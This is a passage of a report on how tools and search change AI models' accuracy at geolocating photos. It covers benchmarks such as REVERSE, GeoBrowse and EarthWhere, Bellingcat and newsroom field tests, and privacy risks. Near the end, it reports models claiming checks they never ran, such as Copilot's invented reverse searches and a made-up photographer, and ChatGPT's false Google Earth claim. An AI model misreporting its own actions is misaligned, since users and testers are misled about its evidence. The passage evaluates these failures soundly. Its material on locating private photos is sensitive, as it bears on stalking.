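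The table gives the share of photos placed within each distance, in percent:

| Tools | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.1 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 73.4 | 85.8 |
| No search | 13.7 | 38.1 | 52.5 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| No zoom | 13.7 | 38.5 | 54.1 | 69.1 | 80.3 |
| No map service | 13.0 | 38.8 | 56.3 | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| Zoom only | 11.5 | 36.9 | 54.2 | 71.1 | 83.7 |

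Removing search lowered accuracy by less than half a point at 1 km but by 7.6 points at 2,500 km, so search seems to have mainly prevented very large errors. Some of those errors probably came from the map service. Zoom and the map service together did worse at 2,500 km than zoom alone, perhaps because many towns share a name and the service can return precise coordinates on the wrong continent. The value of search therefore depends on the other tools available. Without the map service, adding search to zoom raised accuracy by 1.9 points at 25 km but lowered it by 0.9 points at 2,500 km.

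Search should help most when a photo contains a legible but obscure name. Jia and colleagues tested this with street photos of shop signs. With all three tools, the model placed 19.7% of the photos within 1 km, compared with 9.2% without tools. This difference is much larger than any in the table above, although the map service may account for part of it.

One of the Flickr photos, of football supporters who have run onto a pitch, shows how the tools can work together. Without tools, the model recognised the event but gave the wrong location. With tools, it zoomed in on an amber-and-black kit, searched for matches that fitted, settled on Wrexham against Boston United in 2007 and gave the location of Wrexham's stadium.

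### REVERSE: reverse image search

*REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to use zoom, text search and a reverse image search on any part of the photo it selects. It also tested the model on Im2GPS3k. The last column below shows the share of photos for which the model gave valid coordinates. The rest count as wrong.

| Version | 1 km (%) | 25 km (%) | 750 km (%) | Answered (%) |
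|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 8.5 | 32.3 | 62.6 | 71.3 |
| Untrained, with tools | 11.2 | 36.0 | 60.9 | 83.0 |
| Trained on 4 million located photos, no tools | 18.1 | 42.5 | 74.8 | 100 |
| Fully trained, with tools | 22.5 | 48.3 | 73.5 | 99.1 |

Accuracy at 25 km rose by 16 points from the first row to the last, and 10.2 of those points came from training without tools. The remaining 5.8 points reflect the combined effect of tools and further training. At 750 km, the final model was slightly worse than the version that answered directly.

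Li and colleagues conclude that tools hurt an untrained model. The table supports this only in part, since tools raised the model's accuracy at 25 km by 3.7 points, but the model also answered more often with tools. Among the photos it answered, the share placed within 25 km fell from 45% to 43%, and the share within 750 km fell from 88% to 73%.

They also tested the fully trained model with some of its tools removed. It placed 48.3% of photos within 25 km with all its tools, 47% without zoom, and 38% without reverse image search. The small effect of removing zoom is unsurprising, because the trained model used it on only about one photo in 14. The scores for the reduced toolkits are all whole percentages, which would be very unlikely if those runs had covered 2,997 photos. If they covered only about 100, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the effect of reverse image search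 is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Search helped less on YFCC4k, a set of everyday scenes with fewer landmarks. REVERSE placed 27.5% of those photos within 25 km of their true location, compared with 35.9% for G3, an earlier method that draws on a database of photos with known locations. According to Li and colleagues, image searches on such scenes tend to return generic or uninformative pages.

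### Deciding which results to trust

A search usually returns a mixture of relevant and irrelevant pages. In one test, an untrained model and REVERSE both received image results that clearly identified a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York. The untrained model decided that the architecture looked more like Chicago, ignored the results and chose the wrong city after a later search. REVERSE accepted the identification and confirmed it with a text search.

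REVERSE has to list the results it considers useful after each search. During training, it earned a reward for agreeing with labels that a larger model had given those results. The reward used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of useful results marked useful, TN the number of useless results left unmarked, FP the number of useless results marked useful, and FN the number of useful results missed. Suppose three of ten results are useful. A model that marks two of them and one useless result scores (2 × 6 − 1 × 1)/21 = 0.52, while a model that marks all ten scores zero. The more familiar F1 score would give 0.46 for marking all ten, so a model could earn a steady reward by marking every result useful.

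Removing this reward lowered accuracy at 25 km from 45.4% to 43.6% in an early stage of training, and removing every reward for good tool use lowered it to 42.2%. The model still listed useful results in both versions, so the experiment measures the benefit of training the model to verify evidence, not the benefit of verification itself.

A search can also appear to confirm a guess without testing it. SpotAgent guessed that one photo showed a parade at Disneyland in California, and it searched for "Disneyland Resort parade animals". The results described parades at Disneyland, and the model treated them as confirmation. The guess was right, but the same query would have returned similar pages if the photo had come from another park.

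### With and without the web

The experiments with the three small models mix the effects of search with those of special training. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, avoided this by switching web search on and off for six commercial models. Their benchmark, EarthWhere, has 500 panoramas, each with four countries to choose from, and 310 images that mostly require a more exact answer, such as a town, a street or coordinates.

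On the panoramas, search lowered accuracy by 1.7% on average. GPT-4o's 13.2% drop accounts for all of that decline if the average weights each model equally. The panoramas gave the models little to search for, because Qian and colleagues had filtered out easy images, such as those with national flags or distinctive writing on shopfronts. In one example, GPT-4o answered correctly from the trees and fencing without search, but with search it overlooked them and chose the wrong country.

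The more exact questions use images from videos on YouTube and on the Chinese site Bilibili. For the YouTube images that needed coordinates, the average results of the six models were:

| Distance from the right spot | No search (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km | 47.3 | 57.0 |
| Within 5 km | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| Within 20 km | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Within 200 km | 81.4 | 79.0 |

Search often turned an approximate location into an exact one, but it also led models away from guesses that had been roughly right. With search, the share of OpenAI o3's guesses within 200 km of the true location fell from 84.2% to 74.0%. REVERSE was also more accurate than its tool-free version at short distance thresholds but slightly less accurate at long ones. SpotAgent was the exception, since removing search from its full toolkit reduced accuracy most at long distance thresholds.

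On the Bilibili images, which are mostly from China, search changed average accuracy by less than 2 points at every distance. There were only about 47 such images, and the models rarely came within 1 km with or without search.

For other questions, models had to name a place. Qian and colleagues scored each answer by how far it remained correct from country down to province, city, county, town and street. Search raised the average score from 72.2% to 76.9% on YouTube images and from 21.4% to 22.8% on Bilibili images. The effect varied by model and image source. With search, o3 gained 10.4 points on YouTube images but lost 1.9 on Bilibili images, while GPT-5 lost 3.3 points on YouTube images but gained 4.5 on Bilibili images.

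### Visual clues and chains of facts

*GeoBrowse* (Geng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests two different skills, finding clues in a photo and researching a fact online, at two levels. The 199 questions in Level 1 ask for a country, state or city, and most require the model to combine two to four weak clues. In one street scene, the writing and the people's appearance narrow the location to several Asian countries, and driving on the left and white number plates then point to Japan.

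The 101 questions in Level 2 add a chain of facts. For the same street scene, the question describes an emperor of the country without naming him, mentions his son, and asks for the consumption tax rate in the year the son died. The answer is 3%, the Japanese rate in 1989. Geng and colleagues built these questions by starting from the location and following links between Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro then replaced the names in the resulting chain with indirect descriptions. A full solution takes 8.4 steps on average.

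GPT-5 answered both levels with different sets of tools:

| Tools | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 17.8 |
| Text search and page reader | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| Image search and page reader | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| Image tools, such as cropping and rotating | 38.6 | 21.2 |
| Code for calculations | 23.1 | 18.6 |
| All | 39.7 | 30.7 |

Image tools alone produced nearly all of the gain on Level 1, while text search produced most of it on Level 2. The benefits overlap on Level 1, where the separate gains from text search, image search and image tools add up to 23.1 points, but using all the tools together produced a gain of only 13.1.

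Level 2 also measures what search adds to questions beyond geography, because its final answers are facts such as a tax rate. Text search with a page reader added 9.2 points, but some of that gain may have little to do with images. In the Japanese example, the descriptions of the emperor and his son are enough to identify the country, so a good researcher could answer without seeing the photo. Running the questions without their images would show how many can be answered this way.

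GPT-5 did better when it chose its own searches than when it followed a fixed sequence of tool calls. The fixed sequence raised its Level 2 score from 17.8% to 23.8%, while letting it choose raised the score to 30.7%. Making more calls did not help by itself, as wrong attempts averaged 15.7 calls and right ones 12.2.

Even in its wrong attempts, GPT-5's tools returned 57% of the key evidence that human experts had listed, compared with 78% in its right ones. Geng and colleagues attributed 38% to 40% of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to the final step of combining the evidence, and only 6% to 7% to misreading the image. On VisualToolBench, misreading the image caused most failures. The difference makes sense because most of the work in a Level 2 question comes after the model has read the image.

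Smaller models more often failed at the start, by misreading the image. This caused 41% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on Level 2. Geng and colleagues also suggest that noisy tool results can mislead weak models, but the evidence is thin because they report both a gain of 2 points and a loss of 1 point for this model on Level 1.

### Inference or lookup

A model with search can give the right location without inferring it from the photo. It may find the same photo with a caption, or a page that lists the benchmark's answers. A user who only wants the location may not care, but a score that includes these cases overstates how well the model can infer locations from visual evidence.

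Some cases fall between finding a photo's published answer and recognizing the place from the image alone. REVERSE identified an observatory in Jaipur, India, from a reverse image search that returned other pictures of the same instrument, then looked up the observatory's coordinates. The search engine did most of the recognition, although none of the pages REVERSE used gave the answer for that particular photo.

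A model may be able to look up the answers in any benchmark whose images have been published. Flickr can show a photo's coordinates, and the original file names in Im2GPS3k contain Flickr user IDs. Jia and colleagues replaced the names with random ones so that SpotAgent couldn't search for them. Renaming a file doesn't stop a reverse image search, which works from the picture itself. Li and colleagues saw no sign that REVERSE had found coordinates this way, but they didn't block Flickr or similar sites. It is therefore hard to say how much of the benefit of reverse image search came from better inference.

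The images in GeoBrowse and the street-level part of EarthWhere come from public videos that explain where the scene is. Qian and colleagues removed location data from the files, but a model might still find the video or a discussion of it. Some of the 10-point gain within 1 km on YouTube images could have come from finding such sources. To remove easy questions, Geng and colleagues discarded those that o4-mini, with tools, solved in all four attempts. This probably also removed some questions whose answers were easy to look up.

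Using unpublished images is the most direct way to prevent a model from finding the original photo. Di Gisi and colleagues used private photos to rule out memorisation, and the same precaution works against search. The model can still find other pictures of the place, which is closer to what a human investigator would do. Field tests, such as those by the investigative group Bellingcat, use real photographs. Anthropic's geolocation test without tools rules out lookup, but it also excludes any legitimate help from search.

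When the questions are already public, evaluators can block sites that might reveal the answers. This applies to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions that people can copy and discuss online. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic classes the exam as a test of agentic search and publishes its blocklist in an appendix, so other researchers can use the same restrictions and look for gaps. But a blocklist covers only pages the evaluator knows about, and new copies of the questions may appear after the test begins.

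Transcript review can catch some of what a blocklist misses. A person or another model looks through the searches and the returned pages for the original photo, its caption or the benchmark's answer. This requires a complete record of what the tools returned. Li and colleagues store REVERSE's search results in a database, and Geng and colleagues scan tool results for the evidence their experts listed. A similar scan could flag pages that contain the answer.

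The evaluator then has to decide how to score the flagged runs. Suppose search raises a model's score from 40 to 55 correct answers out of 100, and the review finds that ten of the 55 came from pages showing the original photos. Counting those ten as wrong leaves 45 correct, a gain of 5 points. That probably understates the gain, because the model might have located some of the ten photos without those pages. Rerunning the ten with the pages blocked would give a better estimate.

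## Field tests on real photographs and comparisons with people

Investigators and journalists have also tested models on real photographs, including unpublished pictures from their own phones. They usually test finished products such as ChatGPT, which combine tools, search and reasoning, so outsiders can't easily separate the effects of each.

### Bellingcat's tests in 2025

In June 2025, Bellingcat asked 20 models to locate 25 of its staff's holiday photos. The photos came from every continent, and some had no recognisable features such as signs or mountains. Google Lens, a reverse image search, was the control. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a blog post on the results, a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and all the other models did worse. o4-mini-high, which is o4-mini at its high effort setting, did best.

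Bellingcat repeated the test two months later, after the release of GPT-5. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reprinted the article as *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Bellingcat had published five of the photos in the meantime, so it used only the other 20. It scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (an accurate and specific place, such as the right neighbourhood or trail).

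GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its Thinking mode. Given a photo of a city street with skyscrapers in the background, o4-mini-high identified the right street, while GPT-5 Thinking got the country wrong. Bellingcat also tested GPT-5 Pro, which cost €200 a month, on five of the hardest photos and found it no more accurate than o4-mini-high.

All these models are now old, but the result is still a warning that more reasoning doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-5 and o4-mini also differ in their training, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning did any harm. Five photos are far too few to rank GPT-5 Pro.

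The best tool in August was Google's AI Mode, a search product that ran on a version of Gemini 2.5. One photo showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. In June, most models had recognised the Netherlands, but many chose Scheveningen, a resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro chose a beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Access to search can't fully explain AI Mode's results, because it also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which searches the web at length before answering.

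### Bellingcat's 52 unpublished photos

Bellingcat made the test harder in October 2026. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) used 52 photos that had never been online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. It tested Grok and models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot. It also tested GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and GeoCLIP, a specialised model that doesn't generate text.

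Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos (19%) within 1 km. With so few photos, that 19% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

Postma and Ramalho conclude that models have improved markedly and can, under specific conditions, narrow down a location faster than a person. They add that no model was close to perfect at finding the exact spot, which an investigator needs before publishing. The improvement is hard to quantify because the photos, the models and the scoring had all changed since 2025.

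GeoSeer's fast version refused four photos as unsuitable for geolocation, Mistral's model refused one, Kimi K2.6 gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one. A missing answer can lower a score more than a bad guess, but an investigator may find a refusal more useful.

Bellingcat is also developing skills and tools for general-purpose AI agents. Postma and Ramalho report that these showed promise in further improving the agents' geolocation in preliminary tests. That would be a gain from tools on realistic photos, but preliminary results are not enough to estimate its size.

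### How the score affects the ranking

Postma and Ramalho used two scores. One comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View images. Haas and colleagues at Stanford University worked out the game's formula from the outside. For a guess *d* kilometres from the right place, it is

score = 5,000 × e^(−*d*/1,492.7)

A guess 2,000 km away scores about 1,309 points, and one 200 km away scores about 4,373. Scores barely differ at short range, where a guess 5 km away gets 4,983 points and one 500 m away gets 4,998. But the difference between 5 km and 500 m would matter a great deal to an investigator looking for a particular building.

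Bellingcat therefore added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100. Cutting an error from 5 km to 500 m raises the score as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

The choice of score can change which model wins, as a smaller test from China shows. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by fact-checkers at the news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), tested six products on ten photos from colleagues' phones, each from a different country. The fact-checkers removed the location data and gave every product the same prompt. The median error was 0.39 km for ChatGPT's free version, running GPT-6, and 0.63 km for Geo-Sleuth, an open-source geolocation tool running GPT-5.6 Sol. But GeoSeer and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, earned the most GeoGuessr points.

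A median doesn't reflect how bad the worst guesses are. ChatGPT and Geo-Sleuth each placed six photos within 1 km, which is enough to put the median error below 1 km, but each missed three photos by more than 25 km. If a model got six photos exactly right and missed four by 5,000 km, its median error would be zero and it would score about 30,700 points. A model that missed all ten by 25 km would have a median error of 25 km but score about 49,200 points.

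With only ten photos, a single guess can also change the median error a lot. Gemini placed five photos within 25 km, but its median error was 259 km. That median is the average of its fifth- and sixth-smallest errors, so the sixth must have been about 500 km. If that guess had also been within 25 km, the median would have been too. The paper tested each photo only once and warns that chance may partly explain the results.

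Geo-Sleuth runs a reverse image search, checks shadows and terrain against maps, and compares the photo with satellite and street-level images before the language model examines the best few candidates. Although this procedure is much more elaborate than a chatbot's, Geo-Sleuth did no better than ChatGPT. The two systems differ in their underlying models as well as their tools, so the comparison can't show what the procedure adds.

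The fact-checkers' difficulty ratings did not always match the products' results. The fact-checkers rated a street in Los Angeles, with a clear bus-stop sign and a landmark building, as the easiest of the ten photos. It ranked seventh in total points, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. All six products placed a photo from Spain within 1 km, though the fact-checkers rated its difficulty 5 out of 10.

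The fact-checkers also compared how the products worked. For a photo of the Chilean coast, ChatGPT identified a pier and found a government decree mentioning a pier, promenade and boathouse in Porvenir Bay. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form when moist wind crosses mountains. The fact-checkers thought searching was faster when a photo showed something built by people. But if the first guess is wrong, a search can keep collecting material about the wrong place, as SpotAgent's query about Disneyland parades could have done.

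### News photos that are already online

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The center gave seven chatbots ten photos by professional photojournalists and asked for the place, date and photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. News sites had published all the photos with credits, so a fact-checker could find this information fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

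Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for those words, which could fit many other photos, instead of searching with the picture itself. Given a picture of a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, o4-mini-high with Deep Research identified it as a photo of a shelled kitchen in Ukraine.

GPT-5 did better than o4-mini-high in this test, the reverse of Bellingcat's result the same summer. GPT-5 got just over a quarter of its answers fully right, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search. A reverse search helps with a published news photo but can't find the original of an unpublished holiday picture, so the two tests reward different skills and their results don't contradict each other.

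Using Deep Research or Extended Thinking led the chatbots to answer more often, but not necessarily more correctly. One image showed a man in flooded Valencia wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt. Grok's Deep Research mode treated the shirt as a location clue, considered California and Italy, and chose Venice, Italy, because other details looked European. Results from 2025 chatbots are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but this case shows how a long search can build on one badly chosen clue.

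### Thousands of photos without tools

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports the largest recent test, in which five models tried to locate 6,000 photos from Flickr without image search, location data from the files or any other tools. Anthropic had removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest across continents.

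These are the results, with three groups of GeoGuessr players for comparison:

| Model or group of players | Median error (km) | Within 1 km (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 | 23.7 |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 | 23.1 |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division | 151 | – |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 | – |
| Opus 5 | 181 | 18.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 385 | 16.7 |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 | – |

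The Flickr photos have been public for years, so a model might have memorised where some of them were taken. Anthropic therefore also tested the models on images from after their training data ended, and the results followed a similar pattern.

With 6,000 photos, the standard error of the share placed within 1 km is only about half a percentage point, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. Mythos 5's median error is about a quarter of Opus 5's, but its share within 1 km is only 5 percentage points higher. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, yet Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km.

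Anthropic writes that the jump in performance from Opus to the Mythos models "seems to stem from improvements in world knowledge and vision". The models had no tools, so better searching or cropping can't explain it. In Anthropic's example, the models were shown a photo of a pub in Cape Town called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 combined the name with other clues and identified the right city. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 associated the name with a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5's reasoning became confused and it answered Melbourne.

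The pub example is better evidence of a difference in knowledge than in vision, because the weaker models had evidently read the name. They associated it with the wrong pub, or gave that association too much weight. Better reasoning about conflicting clues could also have contributed, and the test doesn't separate that from knowledge. Separating the two would require varying the reasoning budget within each model, or asking the models to transcribe the visible text before they guess.

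### Why the comparison with champions is only a proxy

Anthropic concludes from the table that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos", though nobody has tested people on these 6,000 photos. The figures for players come from 458 GeoGuessr duels that Haas and colleagues analysed, in which players saw Street View scenes.

Some of the differences favour the players. They could turn the camera and move along the road, while the models received a single still image. Players can also use clues that are found in Street View but not in a tourist's photo. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) found in *GeoRC* that expert players often cite the camera's quality, the car that carried it, or which roads Google has photographed.

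Other differences could favour the models. People often photograph famous places, whereas a random stretch of road may contain nothing but trees and a fence. But Flickr photos also vary more, and many were taken away from roads. It isn't obvious which set is harder overall, so comparing a median of 37 km on one with 151 km on the other can't show how far ahead the model is.

GeoGuessr also rewards a narrower skill than investigators need. A player wins by guessing closer than an opponent, even if both guesses are in the wrong region. *Mission* reports that ETHAN, a framework that guides models through step-by-step reasoning, won 85.4% of its GeoGuessr games but located only 28.7% of images to within 1 km. Unlike players in a duel, professional investigators can also spend hours comparing a photo with satellite images.

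### Experts and models on the same kind of scene

Talreja and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared models with three players from GeoGuessr's top division, including Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, on 500 of the game's Street View scenes. All three explained their guesses for the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves, producing 800 written explanations. The models also had to explain their guesses and had no tools.

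The researchers used a language model to compare each tested model's explanation with an expert's. Precision measures how well, on average, the statements in the tested model's explanation match the expert's. Recall measures how well the expert's statements match the tested model's, and F1 combines the two.

| Who answered | Right country (%) | Agreement with an expert's explanation (F1) |
|---|---|---|
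| Radu Casapu | 97.3 | 56.7, average of the three experts |
| Joshua Diao | 96.7 | |
| Tejas Santanam | 90.0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4 | 29.1 |
| Text model told the location, with no image | – | 18.1 |

Two of the experts beat the best model at naming the country, and the third did slightly worse. The experts' percentages are consistent with a total of 150 scenes, the shared set, and the models' with all 500, so the two groups probably didn't answer the same set. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have. Naming the country is an easier task than Anthropic's or Bellingcat's, so these scores don't show whether the experts or the models would get closer to the exact location.

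The models date from 2025 and are older than those in Anthropic's test. Even so, Casapu said in Georgia Tech's own account of the study (2026) that perhaps only a handful of players could still outperform some of the best models.

The experts' explanations differed, so their average agreement was only 56.7. The best models scored 13 points lower. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a base model in many of the training experiments, scored closer to the text model that had invented its evidence without seeing anything. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' explanations best but named the right country much less often than Gemini.

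Much of the difference came from small details. The experts noticed distant snow poles, the dashes at the edge of a road and the striped ends of a bridge, but the models missed them. Talreja and colleagues suggest that shrinking the image may have erased such details. They didn't test whether crops from the original image would recover them.

### Invented clues and invented tools

The explanations also included things that weren't in the image, such as road signs in a particular language. James Hays, one of the researchers, notes that the invented details usually agree with the model's guess, even when the guess is right. He suspects that the model recognises a place from many cues at once and then looks for evidence to support its answer. If so, making the model write a longer explanation won't improve the guess that came before it.

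Some models wrote that they had checked Google Maps or Google Earth, although they had no tools. Commercial products also describe checks they haven't made. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot wrote that it had extracted location data that the file didn't contain, run three reverse image searches and consulted copyright records. It then attributed a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar to a "John Smith" in Moscow. In The Paper's test, ChatGPT wrote that it had matched the terrain in Google Earth, but later wrote that it hadn't.

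Field testers can't rely on a product's own account of the tools it used. They need a log of the actual tool calls, which many consumer products don't provide in full. Without one, testers might credit search for a gain when the model had recognised the place without searching.

### Locating ordinary people's photos

*Nowhere to Hide?*, published by the privacy charity Privacy International in February 2026, finds that widely available models can locate personal photos quickly and accurately even after someone has removed the GPS data, and that most people don't know this. The risks it identifies for people who post photos include stalking through covert surveillance, exposure of private addresses and profiling by companies. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the project behind it, a collaboration between the charity and three universities.

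*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the project's tests of 25 models on four datasets. Accuracy reached 61% on images that resemble social media posts. The study also counted cases in which a model gave no answer. The models are more than a year old, so the 61% figure is weak evidence of how accurate the best current models are.

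The Map Room noted in 2025 that privacy risks may not depend on the kind of technology that analyses a photo, since Google Lens was then nearly as good as the best chatbots. This is true of photos that resemble something already online. For an unpublished photo of a quiet street, the ability to combine weak clues matters more, and Anthropic's results show that models have considerable ability to do this without a search engine.

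### What the different designs can separate

The tests make different compromises between realism and control:

| Test | Images | What the systems could use |
|---|---|---|
| Bellingcat, August 2025 | 20 holiday photos | Features of each product |
| Tow Center, 2025 | 10 published news photos | Features of each product |
| The Paper, November 2026 | 10 photos from phones | Features of each product |
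| Anthropic, September 2026 | 6,000 Flickr photos | No tools |
| *GeoRC*, July 2026 | 500 Street View scenes | No tools |

The journalists' tests come closest to what a user would experience. But when one product beats another, the reason could be its model, its search engine, its hidden instructions or the length of its reasoning. The products also change without notice. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI withdrew o4-mini-high from ChatGPT, so Bellingcat could no longer use the model that had won its June test.

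Small samples make even the rankings uncertain. Suppose one model places 28 of 52 photos within 25 km and another places 23. Only the first model is right on eight photos, and only the second is right on three. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time. Only large differences between models are reliable in a test of this size.

Anthropic's test has enough photos to detect small differences, but it can't show how much tools would add. Bellingcat could measure this on realistic material by testing the same model with and without the new agentic tools on photos Bellingcat hasn't published. It could also time its investigators on the same photos to compare them with the model.

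## What evaluations without tools or reasoning budgets measure

Anthropic's photo test measures a model's unaided ability, meaning what it can infer from a picture using only its own knowledge and reasoning. Bellingcat's 2025 tests show how close a person could get to the correct location by giving the picture to a finished product. This system performance depends on the tools, search engine and reasoning budget as well as the model.

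Limiting a model's reasoning further narrows what an evaluation measures. GPT-5.5 solved two of the 85 tracing, counting and geometry puzzles that Zhang and colleagues wrote when it answered immediately, nine at its highest reasoning effort, and 32 when it could write and run code. The model can solve more than a third of these puzzles with ordinary software, but someone who saw only the first result would conclude that it can't do them.

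### Which decisions need which answer

| Decision | What the evaluator needs to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Did a new encoder or training method help? | Unaided ability | No tools, same images and reasoning budget |
| Which model should a company buy? | System performance | The company's own tools and budget |
| Is the model safe to release? | System performance for a capable misuser | Best available tools, large budget, safeguards off |
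| Do the safeguards work? | How much they reduce that performance | The same test with safeguards on and off |
| How much do posted photos reveal? | Both | Unpublished photos, with and without search |

A developer that has changed its vision encoder should test without tools, because a crop tool can make up for a weak encoder and hide the effect of the change. But the same test could mislead a company choosing a model to inspect shop shelves, because it can miss differences that appear only when the models use tools. On VisualNeedle, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within 6 points of each other without tools and 37 points apart with a crop tool.

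Anthropic makes a related distinction in its September system card. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but the company tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5.1 to see what the general public will get.

Leaving image search out of a chatbot, so that strangers can't use it to find people, would not protect locations that the model can identify without search. Mythos 5 placed 23% of Anthropic's photos within 1 km without any tools. If search did make a model much better at locating photos, leaving it out would help only against people who can't add their own. Anyone who uses a model through a programming interface can connect it to a search engine.

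### How many errors the tools removed

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when models start from different scores, since a model that is already right 85% of the time can gain at most 15 points. The share of errors removed allows for this. If *N* is the score without tools and *W* the score with them, both in percent, the share is

*R* = (*W* − *N*) / (100 − *N*)

On Chartography, the chart-reading test, Fable 5.1 got 57.4% of the answers wrong without tools and 13.8% wrong with them, so tools removed 76% of its errors (*R* = 43.6/57.4). The table gives the same calculation for all three of Anthropic's comparisons. For BenchCAD, the test of rebuilding mechanical parts, "errors" means how far the overlap falls short of a perfect score.

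| Test | Model | Errors without tools (%) | Errors with tools (%) | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Fable 5.1 | 57.4 | 13.8 | 76 |
| | Fable 5 | 63.4 | 15.8 | 75 |
| | Opus 5 | 70.4 | 17.0 | 76 |
| BenchCAD | Fable 5.1 | 56.3 | 15.7 | 72 |
| | Fable 5 | 62.4 | 32.5 | 48 |
| | Opus 5 | 63.4 | 17.9 | 72 |
| GDP.pdf | Fable 5.1 | 14.6 | 14.9 | −2 |
| | Fable 5 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 25 |
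| | Opus 5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 13 |

Tools cut Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 on Chartography from 13.0 points to 3.2. They removed about 76% of each model's errors, which shrank the gap between them by about the same proportion, so the smaller lead doesn't mean that Opus 5 was better at using tools. Fable 5.1 made 18% fewer errors than Opus 5 without tools and 19% fewer with them. A user who has to find and correct the mistakes would notice about the same relative advantage either way.

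On BenchCAD, by contrast, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 0.010 without tools and trailed by 0.146 with them, because tools removed only 48% of Fable 5's errors. The 0.010 lead is no bigger than the difference Anthropic expects between its sample of parts and the full set, so the two models were effectively tied without tools. On GDP.pdf, the document test, tools reversed the order of all three models, but no two were more than 2.7 points apart in either condition. With 100 documents, the reversal could easily be chance.

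VisualNeedle has a somewhat better example of a reversal. Doubao-Seed-1.8 beat the newer Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro by 4.8 points without tools and lost to it by 5.0 with a crop tool, but 300 questions are barely enough to establish either difference. There is stronger evidence that no-tools tests miss large differences between models than that they rank the wrong model higher by a clear margin.

### Why a fixed correction fails

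Neither of two simple corrections reliably predicts a model's score with tools from its score without them. Adding Fable 5.1's 43.6-point gain from tools to Opus 5's Chartography score without tools predicts 73.2%, but Opus 5 scored 83.0% with tools. Assuming instead that tools remove 76% of errors predicts every with-tools score on Chartography to within a point, but is far off on the other two tests. It predicts 0.85 for Fable 5 on BenchCAD, where the model scored 0.675, and 96.5% for Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf, where it scored 85.1%.

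Part of the reason is that tools can also spoil correct answers. Suppose they fix a share *a* of a model's wrong answers and spoil a share *b* of its right ones. With *N* and *W* now written as fractions,

*W* = *N*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *N*)*a*

and so

*R* = *a* − *bN*/(1 − *N*)

If tools correct half of a model's wrong answers and spoil 5% of its right ones, they cut errors by 45% for a model that scores 50% without tools, but by only 5% for one that scores 90%. A no-tools score gives the model's starting accuracy (*N*), but not the share of wrong answers that tools correct (*a*) or the share of right answers they spoil (*b*). Both shares depend on the task, the toolkit and how well the model uses it.

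*R* is also calculated as if tools could remove every error, but some remaining errors may come from a faulty answer key or an unanswerable question, as is possible on VisualNeedle. *R* can also change from one version of a model to the next, even on the same test. Fable 5.2 already reads many of the Chartography charts that earlier models had to enlarge, and enlarging may not help with the charts it still gets wrong. Its score with tools may therefore be lower than the roughly 94% it would reach if they removed 76% of its errors.

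### The case for testing without tools

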